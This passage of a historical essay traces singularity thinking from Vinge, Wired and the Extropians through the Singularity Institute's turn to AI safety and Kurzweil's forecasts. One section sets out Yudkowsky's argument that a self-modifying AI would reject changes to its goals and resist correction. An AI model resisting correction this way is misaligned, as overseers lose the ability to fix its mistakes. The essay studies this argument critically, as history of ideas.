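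When Kelly offered him an imaginary trip through time, Vinge chose to go fifty years ahead. By then, he said, either the singularity would have happened or it would be clear why it could not. His answer pointed to 2045, fifteen years after the latest date he had given in Ohio. The question was playful, though, so he may not have been deliberately revising his forecast.

Vinge used the word "optimism" in the interview, but uneasily. He said that he would like to be much smarter and live forever, then compared a person who kept growing to a thimble of indigo dye. The dye would turn the water in a bathtub blue, leave a trace of colour in a swimming pool, and be invisible in the Atlantic. He concluded that sufficiently "radical optimism" raises the most basic questions about identity and desire.

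Kelly printed the interview without committing himself to Vinge's forecast. In a passage quoted by the Tow Center, the historian Fred Turner says Kelly thought of himself as "a convener of interesting ideas", like the host of an online discussion. Kelly seems to have expected something quite different from Vinge. Edge's *Digerati* (1996) reports his belief that "computers are over", because computation had already caused all the social changes it was going to cause. He thought the next revolution would come from using chips to communicate. He was right that communication would be important, but badly wrong that computation would cause no more social change.

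### The Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age

Network enthusiasts soon had a political programme. In August 1994 the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank close to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, published *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age*, a manifesto by Dyson, Gilder and colleagues (1994). Gingrich became Speaker of the House in January 1995 and appeared on the cover of *Wired* that August, as Schneider (2025) recalls in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology Is Alive and Well*.

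The four named authors were well connected. Esther Dyson published a newsletter for the computer industry. George Gilder, a conservative writer, had predicted that networked "telecomputers" would strengthen democracy and capitalism everywhere (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Background Books*, 1994). Alvin Toffler had divided history into three waves, based on farming, industry and knowledge. George Keyworth had been Reagan's science adviser.

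"Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age" (1994) declared that the central event of the twentieth century was "the overthrow of matter". It argued that wealth now came from knowledge, which people could copy at almost no cost, so mass production and large bureaucracies would give way to variety and small enterprises. It suggested that a government suited to this age might be half the size of the existing one or smaller. In the meantime, it wanted the existing government to deregulate telecommunications, define property rights in cyberspace and let companies write off computers faster for tax.

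Like singularity forecasts, the manifesto expressed certainty about the future and described accelerating growth. Dyson and colleagues wrote that "the Third Wave will arrive" and treated only the transition as something politics could affect, much as Vinge thought people could influence how a singularity began but could not prevent it. They also described the growth of cyberspace as "already explosive and getting faster", because computers, storage, software and networks were all improving and each made the others more useful.

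They also gave figures, reporting that the internet linked 2.2 million computers and was growing by 10 to 15% a month. If it had kept that up, the number of connected computers would have equalled the world's population of about 5.6 billion after

$$t = \frac{\ln(5.6 \times 10^9 / 2.2 \times 10^6)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

months, where $g$ is the monthly growth rate. At 15% this takes 56 months and at 10% it takes 82, so the date falls between April 1999 and June 2001. At the start of 2001 the internet actually linked about 110 million computers. That was still a fiftyfold increase, but it works out at about 5% a month. Dyson and colleagues did not make this projection themselves. Even so, their figures show why people at the time found it easy to believe that something enormous was only a few years away.

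But superhuman machines play no part in the manifesto, so at most it supported the claim about accelerating change, not Good's intelligence explosion. It did get serious attention. An academic journal reprinted it in 1996 with several replies, including one titled "Cybercowboys on the New Frontier", according to the bibliography site researchr.

### Turner's history of Brand's circle

Dyson and colleagues wrote that Americans had gained almost universal access to personal computers, which "no political coalition ever subsidized". Stewart Brand gave the credit to the counterculture in a 1995 *Time* article, "We Owe It All to the Hippies". Fred Turner examined Brand's account closely and found that it left out a great deal, including the Pentagon's role.

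*From counterculture to cyberculture* (Turner, 2006) begins with the military laboratories of the Second World War and the Cold War, which were less rigid than people often imagine. Scientists, soldiers and administrators worked there across the usual boundaries of rank and discipline. They learned to describe machines, organizations and living things all as systems that process information and respond to feedback.

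In Turner's account, the counterculture had two wings. One marched against the Vietnam War and organized politically. The other, which he calls the New Communalists, had given up on politics and founded communes, hoping to change society through shared experience and small-scale technology. Its members rejected the army but eagerly read the theorists of feedback and information. Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog* for them in 1968.

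The catalogue's office was a few blocks from the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to extend people's mental abilities. From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency paid for much of his work. On 9 December 1968 he showed 3,000 engineers a system with a mouse, linked text and shared editing between distant sites, while Brand operated one of the cameras. Members of the laboratory visited communes. Turner describes how Brand introduced the two groups and publicized what they did together.

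When the communes failed in the 1970s, Brand took up O'Neill's idea of space colonies. In the early 1980s he returned to computers and declared that engineers were the communes' true heirs. In 1985 he gathered many of his contacts on the WELL, an online discussion service. Kelly, Barlow and Dyson belonged to this network, and Turner writes that its members helped create *Wired*.

This history helps explain how Vinge's essay moved from a government symposium to *Whole Earth Review* within a year, since the two worlds were already connected. It also gives context for his idea of intelligence amplification. In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider had expressed a very similar hope, that people closely coupled to computers would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He ran the Pentagon's computing office in the early 1960s and could fund work toward that goal.

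### "The Californian Ideology" and its critics

Two British academics, Barbrook and Cameron (1995), judged the same mixture of hippies, engineers and businessmen more harshly. In *The Californian Ideology*, they attacked what they saw as a new orthodoxy combining cybernetics, free-market economics and the counterculture's love of personal freedom. They named *Wired*, Brand and Kelly among its promoters. The essay appeared in *Mute*, a London magazine, in September 1995, and a longer version circulated on the mailing list nettime (1995). In the longer version, they suggested that in a time of profound change, people will listen to anyone with a simple explanation of what is happening.

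"The Californian Ideology" argued that believers in this ideology gave markets the credit for things that public money had built. The British government helped pay for Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator in the nineteenth century. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. The German army refused to fund Konrad Zuse's promising computer designs of the late 1930s. California itself depended on public irrigation, roads and universities, and on decades of orders for missiles and electronics. When Japanese companies threatened the American chip industry, its libertarian executives joined a government-backed consortium.

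Barbrook and Cameron also objected to the tone of inevitability, because if technology and markets will determine the future by themselves, political debate about it is a waste of time. They wrote little about AI, which they treated as a fantasy of slave labour without slaves, and they mentioned the Extropians only in passing, as a cult. Vinge only partly fits their description. He too thought the outcome unstoppable, but partly because of military competition between governments, and the prospect frightened him.

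The public-money argument explains the inventions well. The internet, the Web and Mosaic all came from publicly funded institutions, as did much of Engelbart's work. But the argument doesn't show that governments could have done the rest. Xerox, a private company, developed Engelbart's ideas further, and competing manufacturers made computers cheap enough for homes. The essay's account of the counterculture is much better supported now than it was at first, thanks to Turner's later history.

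The essay's evidence about California was thin. In the interview *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), Barbrook said that he and Cameron had been too busy setting up a master's degree in London to do research in California. They relied on books, magazines and the internet. These sources can show what *Wired* printed, but they are weak evidence of what thousands of engineers believed.

*Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023) describes the main replies. Rossetto called the essay an "utterly laughable Marxist/Fabian kneejerk" and said that it misunderstood how technology spreads. He argued that rich customers have to buy new products early, at high prices, before everyone else can afford them. This fits the history of personal computers fairly well, but it does not answer the point about who paid for the underlying research.

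Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, objected that faith in technology had hardly been typical of the movement. Turner's distinction between the two wings suggests that Kaplan was right about the marchers but wrong about many of the commune-dwellers. The Italian writer Franco Berardi thought Europe's technological backwardness counted against state intervention. Celia Pearce, a game designer, accepted much of the diagnosis but said its authors had ignored the personal risks that people like her were taking.

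A more recent objection is that the debate has given the counterculture too much attention, since conservatives didn't need it to become interested in computers. In The Guardian's *Headed for technofascism* (2025), the researcher Becca Lewis traces Silicon Valley's right-wing politics to the 1990s. Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* summarizes her work on Gilder, who made his name attacking feminism before becoming one of the valley's most fervent promoters.

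### Recession, Japan and cancelled projects

The people these writers argued about were unusually hopeful for their time. The United States was in recession from July 1990 to March 1991, and unemployment kept rising until it reached 7.8% in June 1992. That month, only 14% of Americans told Gallup they were satisfied with how things were going in the country, compared with about two-thirds just after the Gulf War in early 1991. In California, the home of the supposed ideology, unemployment was still above 9% in 1993.

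Many Americans also expected Japan to lead the world in the future. In a 1989 poll for *Business Week*, about two-thirds of them considered Japan's economy a greater threat than the Soviet armed forces. Paul Tsongas, who ran for president in 1992, liked to say that the Cold War was over and Japan had won. Krueger made much the same point at Vinge's symposium. In 1994, after the economy had recovered, Dyson and colleagues described "a decade of angst" that had ended in American success.

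The end of the Cold War was bad for the kind of research that Vinge's audience did. Defence spending fell by about a fifth after inflation between 1990 and 1995, and California lost well over a hundred thousand aerospace jobs. In June 1993 NASA's planned space station survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote. In October Congress ended the agency's year-old search for radio signals from other civilisations.

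That same month Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas and the largest physics experiment ever attempted. Its estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and workers had already dug about 23 of the 87 kilometres of tunnel. During the Cold War, supporters could argue that such a project showed that America led the world. Congress cancelled it in the same year that a European physics laboratory gave away the Web.

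AI was out of favour as well. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in disappointment in 1992. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to judge each one. AI's share of coverage fell after 1987 and reached its lowest point in 1995, the year of Kelly's interview with Vinge. The link between AI and science fiction in this coverage was strongest in the early 1990s.

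However, hopeful articles about AI outnumbered gloomy ones by two or three to one over the thirty years as a whole. Journalists had mostly lost interest in AI rather than turned against it.

Optimism is a doubtful explanation for Vinge's essay, chiefly because he wrote it largely as a warning. He hoped that human minds could be amplified, but most of the text concerns dangers he did not know how to prevent. The essay also came before the boom now associated with the 1990s. Netscape, which made the leading Web browser, first sold shares to the public in August 1995, more than two years after the symposium.

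NASA's hard times may even have helped. The volunteers of Vision-21 might have felt less need to invite a novelist if the agency had been rich, confident and free of the short-term pressure that Landis complained about.

### Emphasis, audience and belief

The climate most clearly affected which futures people wrote about. Writers who expected great changes now stressed networks, markets and self-organizing systems, as Kelly and "A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age" did. Central planning lost favour as the Soviet Union, which had practised it on the largest scale, collapsed.

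Fear of nuclear war also faded. In December 1991 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock to seventeen minutes before midnight, the furthest from midnight it has ever been. Vinge's writing shows the change. In his 1983 column a nuclear war held technology back, while in his 1993 essay it was mainly a stall in computer hardware. Two years later he told Kelly that the apparent absence of other civilisations could mean either that they destroy themselves or that they become too strange to contact. He had come to favour the second explanation because, he said, he could see people "becoming weird" before his eyes. He did not mention the end of the Cold War, though self-destruction would have been harder to dismiss in 1983.

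Vinge may not have reached more people in the 1990s than he had in the 1980s. *Omni* was selling well over half a million copies a month when it printed his column in 1983. In a 1996 speech, published by the Cato Institute as *Cyberspace vs. State*, a founder of *Wired* said the magazine guaranteed advertisers a circulation of 300,000. Vinge's largest magazine audience therefore probably came during the tense early 1980s, and in the 1990s he gained a different one. *Wired* reached people who built networks, invested in them or wrote about them, and the same founder had been invited to address politicians and executives at Davos. Such readers could later pay for conferences and institutes.

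It is harder still to establish whether more people came to believe the forecast. Circulation figures count copies sold, but buyers may skip an article or laugh at it. Writers may cite a text in order to disagree with it. Opinion polls would be better evidence, but there seems to be no poll from these years about superhuman machines. The *Wired* founder's speech cited a finding that 76% of Americans regarded being online as the "wave of the future", but that is a belief about networks. Pérez-Urbina (2025) faced the same difficulty in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* and declined to guess how the public statements of today's AI executives affect audiences, because that would take extensive research on those audiences.

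Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of people losing control of AI in thirty years of *New York Times* articles, and the share of AI articles that raised this fear grew mainly towards the end of the period. If Vinge's warning had won many converts by 1995, they left little trace in the newspaper. The mood of the early 1990s most likely influenced who passed his forecast on, without persuading the public that it was true.

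### France and the Minitel

France offers a partial test, because millions of French people were using a computer network while most Americans had never been online. In the early 1980s the state telephone company began giving households free terminals for the network, Minitel. Once enough people had terminals, private companies and community groups began offering services on it. Barbrook recalled booking seats on a high-speed train through Minitel in 1984. A friend of his used a Minitel discussion forum to fund a Paris radio station, and Oliver Tambo, the head of the African National Congress, was once a guest on the forum.

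Minitel is a good counterexample to Rossetto's claim about rich early customers, since the French state created a mass market by giving the equipment away. In March 1994 it looked strong enough that Thierry Lehoux of the London School of Economics posted a paper on whether it might kill the internet, though he admitted that his analysis was not impartial. But the service was hard to extend abroad, and Barbrook concedes that getting Europe's national telephone monopolies to work together would have been very difficult.

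Computer networks came into common use in France earlier than in the United States, through Minitel, but no French forecast of the time became nearly as well known as Vinge's. French officials presented Minitel as a public service, and people could use it to look up telephone numbers without believing that it would transform society. This fits the view that California's mixture of markets, science fiction and counterculture did more than the technology to spread the idea of a singularity.

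But the two cases differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question. Vinge wrote in English and already had American readers, so language alone might explain much of the gap. The machines also differed. A Minitel terminal was a screen and keyboard that could do almost nothing when disconnected, and a terminal in 1994 worked much like one from 1984. An American who had bought three personal computers in those ten years had seen each one greatly outperform the last, and could imagine further improvement without reading about it in a magazine.

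## The Extropians and the founding of the Singularity Institute, 1988 to 2005

### *Extropy* and its principles

In 1988 two graduate students at the University of Southern California, Max O'Connor and Tom Bell, started *Extropy*, a magazine for people who wanted technology to take them beyond the limits of the human body and mind. They also founded the Extropy Institute and helped run an email list. The members, mostly Californian and mostly libertarian, called themselves Extropians.

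O'Connor was a British philosopher who promoted cryonics, which means freezing dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He changed his name to Max More to remind himself "always to improve, never to be static", as James Hughes recounts in *The Politics of Transhumanism*. Bell wrote under the name T. O. Morrow.

The magazine was small. Reboil's online index, *Extropy*, lists 17 issues up to 1996, and in *The Extropian Creed* the AI researcher Ben Goertzel puts the magazine's readership at several thousand subscribers. Vinge's column in *Omni* had reached a far larger audience, but its readers could do little more than write to the editor, while people on the Extropians' mailing list could argue about the singularity for weeks.

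Max More published a first set of principles in 1990, according to Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. Version 2.6, which More (1996) posted to the list as *The Extropian Principles*, had five: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. It mentions the singularity under Dynamic Optimism, as something towards which progress was accelerating "in the eyes of some of us", so an Extropian did not have to believe the forecast.

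More asked Extropians to be optimistic and to dismiss "gloom, defeatism, and ingrained cultural negativism", and he rejected environmentalists who predicted disaster. His reading list included Drexler, Moravec and Vinge, as well as a book co-edited by Herman Kahn that argued the earth was not running out of resources. Vinge had presented the singularity largely as a danger, but the Extropians treated it mainly as a reason to develop technology faster.

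Extropians cared about the wording of their principles. *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998) raised the number of principles to seven and renamed Boundless Expansion as Perpetual Progress. In *v2.5 vs v3.0*, a member complained in capital letters about losing a phrase they had been chanting for years. More (2000) replied in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0* that the old name had suggested growth for its own sake to many people, as if Extropians wanted to pave over the universe.

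### From free markets to self-organizing machines

The principle of spontaneous order connected the Extropians' politics with their expectations about technology. More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, began with the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. Much useful knowledge is tacit, meaning people can act on it but cannot write it down for an official. Economic statistics are also out of date by the time a planner receives them. Prices solve both problems, because a producer's skill shows up in what they charge without anyone having to explain it.

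More then pointed to the same pattern outside economics. Evolution produced complicated animals without a designer. The brain has no central processor, and an artificial neural network organizes itself when it receives feedback on its answers. He also took up a proposal by Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller for programs to bid against each other for memory and storage. He inferred from these cases that AI would advance further by self-organization than by following programmers' rules.

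The Extropians had turned Hayek's theory of how a market uses knowledge into a theory of how technology improves, and More applied it to people too. He wanted to abolish the US Food and Drug Administration and the laws that restricted genetic and chemical self-enhancement. He argued that individuals who experimented on themselves in many different ways would discover things that a planner would miss, and others could copy what worked. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* states the idea more bluntly: "selection must be allowed to take place for progress to occur".

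More was right about neural networks. But each of today's leading AI systems also needs a company to choose its training data and goals, and only a few companies can afford the computers. More's essay allows for this mixture of planning and spontaneous order. The theory is weaker support for a singularity forecast, because it explains why free experiment should produce improvements but not how fast they will come.

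More's argument that no planner could coordinate an economy, however powerful its computers, also raises a problem, because a superintelligence would be the most powerful planner imaginable. If even a superintelligence could not coordinate an economy, it would be less formidable than many Extropians expected, and if it could, part of the case for markets would disappear.

### The *Wired* profile and the people on the list

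*Wired*, which shared much of the Extropians' optimism, profiled them in October 1994. The writer, Ed Regis, was fond of them and described customs such as a handshake that ended with both people flinging their hands toward the ceiling. In March 1995 the *Observer*, a British newspaper, put them on the cover of its magazine. In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" that wanted to live forever and privatize the oceans. The *Ottawa Citizen* ran his article six days later under the title *Up, up and away*.

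This made the Extropians better known but not more respectable. In late 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, urged members who were drafting a promotional letter to avoid the word "Extropian". *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (Twirlip of Greymist, 1996) quotes him as saying that they were "packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

Several members later became far more influential than the magazine. Nick Szabo wrote four articles for *Extropy* and went on to design a forerunner of bitcoin. Hal Finney, a programmer, wrote two and in 2009 received the first bitcoin payment. J. Storrs Hall, who had presented his "utility fog" at Vinge's symposium, wrote six. Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was also on the list, became two of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI.

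Robin Hanson was mainly interested in betting. In 1990 he proposed markets in which people would bet on disputed scientific and technical questions, with the odds serving as a public estimate. Max More recommended the idea in 1991 for forecasting when cheap space launches or Drexler's assemblers would arrive. People who were confident and wrong about the singularity would have lost money in such markets, but anyone who expected money to be worthless afterwards would have had little reason to bet on it.

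### Whether growth could run away

Hanson was also the list's most persistent sceptic about sudden growth. In November 1996 he suggested that each step in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that it would take longer, even for the smarter beings attempting it. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* with what he called "recursive Moore's Law", the series of ever shorter doublings that Ord also discusses. If the researchers are themselves computers and their first doubling takes two years, computing power becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky claimed that this growth would overcome any increase in difficulty.

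That is not correct, because his figures assume that each doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each one takes $h$ times as much work as the one before. After $n$ doublings the researchers think $2^n$ times as fast, so the next doubling takes

$$2\left(\frac{h}{2}\right)^n$$

calendar years.

| Work compared with previous doubling ($h$) | Years for the first four doublings | Result |
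|---|---|---|
| Same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | infinite after 8 years |
| 2 times | 2, 2, 2, 2 | steady exponential growth |
| 3 times | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | growth slows down |

The last row shows Hanson's possibility. Later evidence on chips supports Yudkowsky more than one might expect. In 2020 a group of economists estimated that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over some twenty doublings, that makes $h$ about 1.15, well below 2. But the model leaves out the time needed to build and test each new machine.

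Eugene Leitl (1996), replying under the same subject line, rejected the premise that computer power was doubling every two years. Memory was hardly getting faster, he wrote, and chips would soon reach the limits of existing manufacturing methods. He expected progress to come in jumps, with a long wait for nanotechnology. He was right about memory, but chipmakers kept improving their methods for decades.

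The argument resumed in September 1998, when Hanson tried to get the list to examine exactly what Vinge was claiming. Hanson pointed out that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. He added that growth barely changed when computers became vastly faster in the twentieth century. Finney replied that there might be a threshold, since computers still did very little of the world's thinking. He suggested that if their total power grew to thousands and then millions of times humanity's, problems might get solved that much faster.

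Hanson answered that even then the economy might double every two years, which would be startling but perhaps not what Vinge meant. Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas faster than society could absorb them. Hanson thought this had long been true and was one of the limits on growth.

Hanson also criticized Yudkowsky's calculation, which had reappeared in the essay "Staring into the Singularity". He pointed out that world population had tripled since 1930 without making computers improve three times as fast, and argued that doubling the number of computer researchers the next year would not halve the doubling time. Another member, Damien Sullivan, observed that engineers already used computers to design better computers, and he saw no reason why this feedback should make growth explosive rather than exponential.

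Yudkowsky partly backed down, saying that he had meant the calculation as an illustration and that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence itself. He then gave a different reason for expecting a singularity: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." With as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could finish in five years. Nobody could check this claim, and it was mainly evidence of his own confidence.

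### Whether people could understand what came after

Members also disagreed about Vinge's claim that people cannot foresee what superhuman minds would do. Many of them often said that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects. Finney argued that this comparison counted against Vinge's claim. A butterfly understands nothing about people but avoids them, which protects it from those who catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches benefit greatly from people. In the same way, people might predict a few simple things about posthumans, such as whether they are dangerous, without understanding their thoughts.

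This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can be foreseen. It is less comforting about survival, because insects acquired their useful habits over many generations in which the ones with worse habits died.

Michael Lorrey proposed that the singularity was more like a horizon. As people grew more intelligent they would see further, so they would never reach it. Vinge agreed that this might describe the experience of someone being enhanced, but he thought the change would probably be as great as the one from a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, to a human. He thought it might be misleading to say that the same person had simply advanced. He noted that few people would call a child an enhanced embryo, although the child grew from an embryo of four cells.

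Vinge thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome. The second most likely, in his view, was that no singularity would happen because programmers never learned to manage complicated software. Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that he would not defend his more dramatic opinions about timing.

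Yudkowsky ended his part of the debate with a parody of the Bible in which the singularity reveals itself to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and others, and "each man saw it as if he himself had invented it". His point holds for the debate itself, in which Hanson, an economist, looked for growth rates and Yudkowsky, who wanted to build an AI, expected intelligence to overturn everything. After years of discussion, the Extropians had better objections but did not agree on what the forecast was.

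### "Singularitarian" becomes the name of an activist

Mark Potts, who wrote for *Extropy* and called himself Mark Plus, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky later asked him for the word and, in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), redefined it as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", which required more than believing that a singularity was likely.

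The change began with a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky (1999) announced it in *LIST: Singularitarians*, explaining that people on the Extropians' list complained of too little practical discussion and too few members with the means to do anything. He would approve each applicant himself, but would relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested, because the movement had plenty of brains and little money. He ruled out subjects including ethics, with narrow exceptions, and whether a given future was desirable. People could discuss those on the Extropians' list.

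In the *Principles* he did exclude anyone who hoped to become the first superhuman and leave everyone else behind, though he called this a matter of definition, not morality. Such a person was not a singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for themselves is not a libertarian. He had come to think that the selfish ethics of some transhumanists were partly an "overreaction of technocapitalist philosophies to the great Communist disaster".

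As Yudkowsky's use of the word "Singularity" changed, his dates changed from predictions to deadlines for a project. "Staring into the Singularity", which he first wrote in 1996, extrapolated existing trends to predict computers equal to humans around 2035. It also urged people to hurry, because each day of delay meant many thousands more deaths from disease and old age. On January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky posted *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, which gave 2010 as a "target date" and explained in an appendix why 2005 would be better. Missing these deadlines showed that the project had failed, but not that the forecast was wrong.

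### The Singularity Institute and the turn to safety

The plan called for a nonprofit, and in July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur, and the new mailing list had been set up to find people like him. The institute's purpose was to build a superhuman AI quickly. The plan has a long section on what to do if someone develops nanotechnology first, but no heading about making the AI safe.

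Yudkowsky had believed that a superintelligent machine would be "super-ethical". He reasoned that if there are moral truths, a mind that understands everything else better than we do should understand those better too, and act on them. This implied that the quickest route to superintelligence was also the kindest, and that trying to control the machine would only hinder it.

Within about eight months of founding the institute he began to doubt this. The argument that eventually changed his aim separates how clever a mind is from what it wants:

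1. Intelligence helps a machine achieve its goals, whatever they happen to be.
2. A machine that can rewrite itself will use its present goals to judge each proposed change.
3. It will therefore tend to reject changes to those goals, because a machine with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones.
4. A mistake in the original goals is then likely to last, and becomes more dangerous as the machine improves.

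So the designers have to get the goals right, or make the machine accept corrections, before it becomes powerful. The argument's weak point is its second step, which assumes that the machine has definite goals and consistently acts on them. People don't always do this, and some change what they care about after reflection. But the argument still justifies caution if a machine might work this way.

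Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles* he wrote that superintelligences with no reason to be fond of humanity might leave people "broken up into spare atoms", but added that the superintelligences might be right and humanity might be wrong. That summer he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long technical proposal for a machine that would treat its goals as possibly mistaken and let its programmers correct them. By 2004 he was proposing that the first superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

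The Atkinses had paid for an organization to build AI fast, so their money explains the institute's founding better than it explains the warning. The warning did give the institute a stronger reason to exist, because it would hardly matter who built a superintelligence if any superintelligence would be good. In 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley, where it soon held the first Singularity Summit. It still expected an intelligence explosion, but it now asked donors to help make one safe.

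### The World Transhumanist Association

Other Extropians were unhappy with the movement's politics. In 1998 several of them, including Bostrom, who was then at the London School of Economics, helped found the World Transhumanist Association. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), the political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier report that the association's members wanted to make transhumanism academically respectable and open to a wide range of political views. Some felt closer to the liberal left and secular humanism than to the politics of the Californian Extropians.

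Max More rejected political parties, even libertarian ones, and thought that economic success reflected moral superiority. Many Extropians wanted to replace the state altogether, with private police and private money. Tom Bell proposed starting a free society called Extropia on the high seas.

Bostrom thought people should generally be free to enhance themselves, but governments should subsidize enhancements that benefit everyone and ban harmful ones. He doubted that competition would preserve everything people value. Leisure and play, for example, might disappear if minds that never stopped working could outcompete the rest.

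Bostrom's larger objection concerned what he called existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Max More had relied on trial and error, in which people try many things and everyone learns from the failures. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that nobody learns from an error that kills everyone. There is also little profit in protecting people who have not been born yet. He concluded that states would have to cooperate to control some technologies, and that preventing extinction could justify overriding a country's sovereignty.

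This seems a sound criticism of More's theory, though it supports less central control than Bostrom sometimes imagined. Bostrom described a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, which might be a superintelligent machine. If a singleton made a terrible mistake, there would be no rival to avoid or correct it. Bell and Taillandier note that libertarian transhumanists objected to the idea.

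The Extropy Institute closed in 2006 and announced that its work was essentially complete. By then, people who worried about superintelligence had their own organizations.

### Three posthuman futures

Taillandier argues that these quarrels involved different ideas of who or what makes history. She studied mostly American sources from the 1960s onwards and distinguishes three posthuman futures, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. Each has a characteristic technology and its own version of liberalism.

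| Future | Technology | What makes history |
|---|---|---|
| Promethean | Cryonics | Individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves |
| Spontaneous | Nanotechnology | The market, which puts scattered knowledge in order |
| Scalar | Artificial superintelligence | Rational decisions that add up everyone's interests over the long term |

More's change of name and his interest in being frozen belong to the first future, and his essay on spontaneous order belongs to the second. Bostrom's singleton belongs to the third, because somebody has to add up the interests of people who may not be born for thousands of years. Taillandier's essay on the same material, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, also includes a conservative strand that aims to preserve intelligence and civilization.

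Her scheme helps explain why a change in technology could bring a change in politics. A person can arrange to be frozen without asking anyone else, and a market can develop nanotechnology, but a superintelligence would affect everybody at once. Individuals, however, moved between the three types or combined them. When Yudkowsky announced his plan to transform the whole world with a single AI project, for example, his message still had "Voting for Libertarians" in its signature.

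## Ray Kurzweil, government technology programmes and Silicon Valley sponsors, 1999 to 2009

While Yudkowsky and Bostrom were turning towards the dangers of superintelligence, Ray Kurzweil was taking a more optimistic forecast to the general public. He was an American inventor, known for a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people and a synthesizer that sounded like a real piano. He began studying technological trends for business reasons. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) recalls his realization in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, not because their developers can't make them work. An inventor therefore has to design for the parts that will be on sale when the product is ready.

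### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil turned this habit into a general theory in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the argument in roughly these steps:

1. People use the products of one stage of technology to make the next, so progress speeds up.
2. As a technology gives better value, people put more money into it, which speeds it up further.
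3. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows an S-curve.
4. Engineers then switch to a new method, which has an S-curve of its own.
5. New methods arrive at ever shorter intervals, and the whole chain keeps growing at least exponentially.

Kurzweil's best evidence came from 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, which he compared by speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Their makers had used five methods in turn, from electromechanical parts to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, which he treated as the S-curve for integrated circuits, to end by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

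The computer scientist Jaron Lanier suspected Kurzweil of choosing data points that fitted his curve. In *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, Kurzweil asked whether Lanier really thought that any device from 1901 gave better value than the machines of 2001. None did, but this shows only that computing became much cheaper, which is consistent with many different curves.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Suppose each method makes computing a thousand times cheaper over twenty years and then stalls. That is about ten doublings, so a steady supply of such methods doubles computing power per dollar every two years. If the next method manages only a hundredfold improvement in the same time, the doubling time rises to three years. If it arrives ten years late, computing improves little for a decade. Five methods in a century are decent evidence that successors usually appear,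 but they don't guarantee a sixth.

### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expected that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge could not tell a machine's conversation from a person's. He dated the singularity to 2045. Vinge had mostly described it as a danger, but Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines. He predicted that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would extend human intelligence and that people would live as long as they wanted.

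Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 by choosing a threshold, not by finding where a formula reaches infinity, since he says that growth rates will stay finite. He calculated that by 2045 the machine intelligence created in a single year would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He expected machines to match all living human brains by the early 2030s, but did not think this would change human life enough to count as the singularity. The date therefore depends on his judgement of how much change is enough, as well as on his graphs.

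He also claimed that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. The figure follows if the pace doubles every decade and each decade counts at the pace reached by its end:

$$10 \times (2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1024) = 20{,}460$$

If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. But there is no agreed unit for measuring a year of progress, so Kurzweil needed another way to show that technology as a whole was speeding up.

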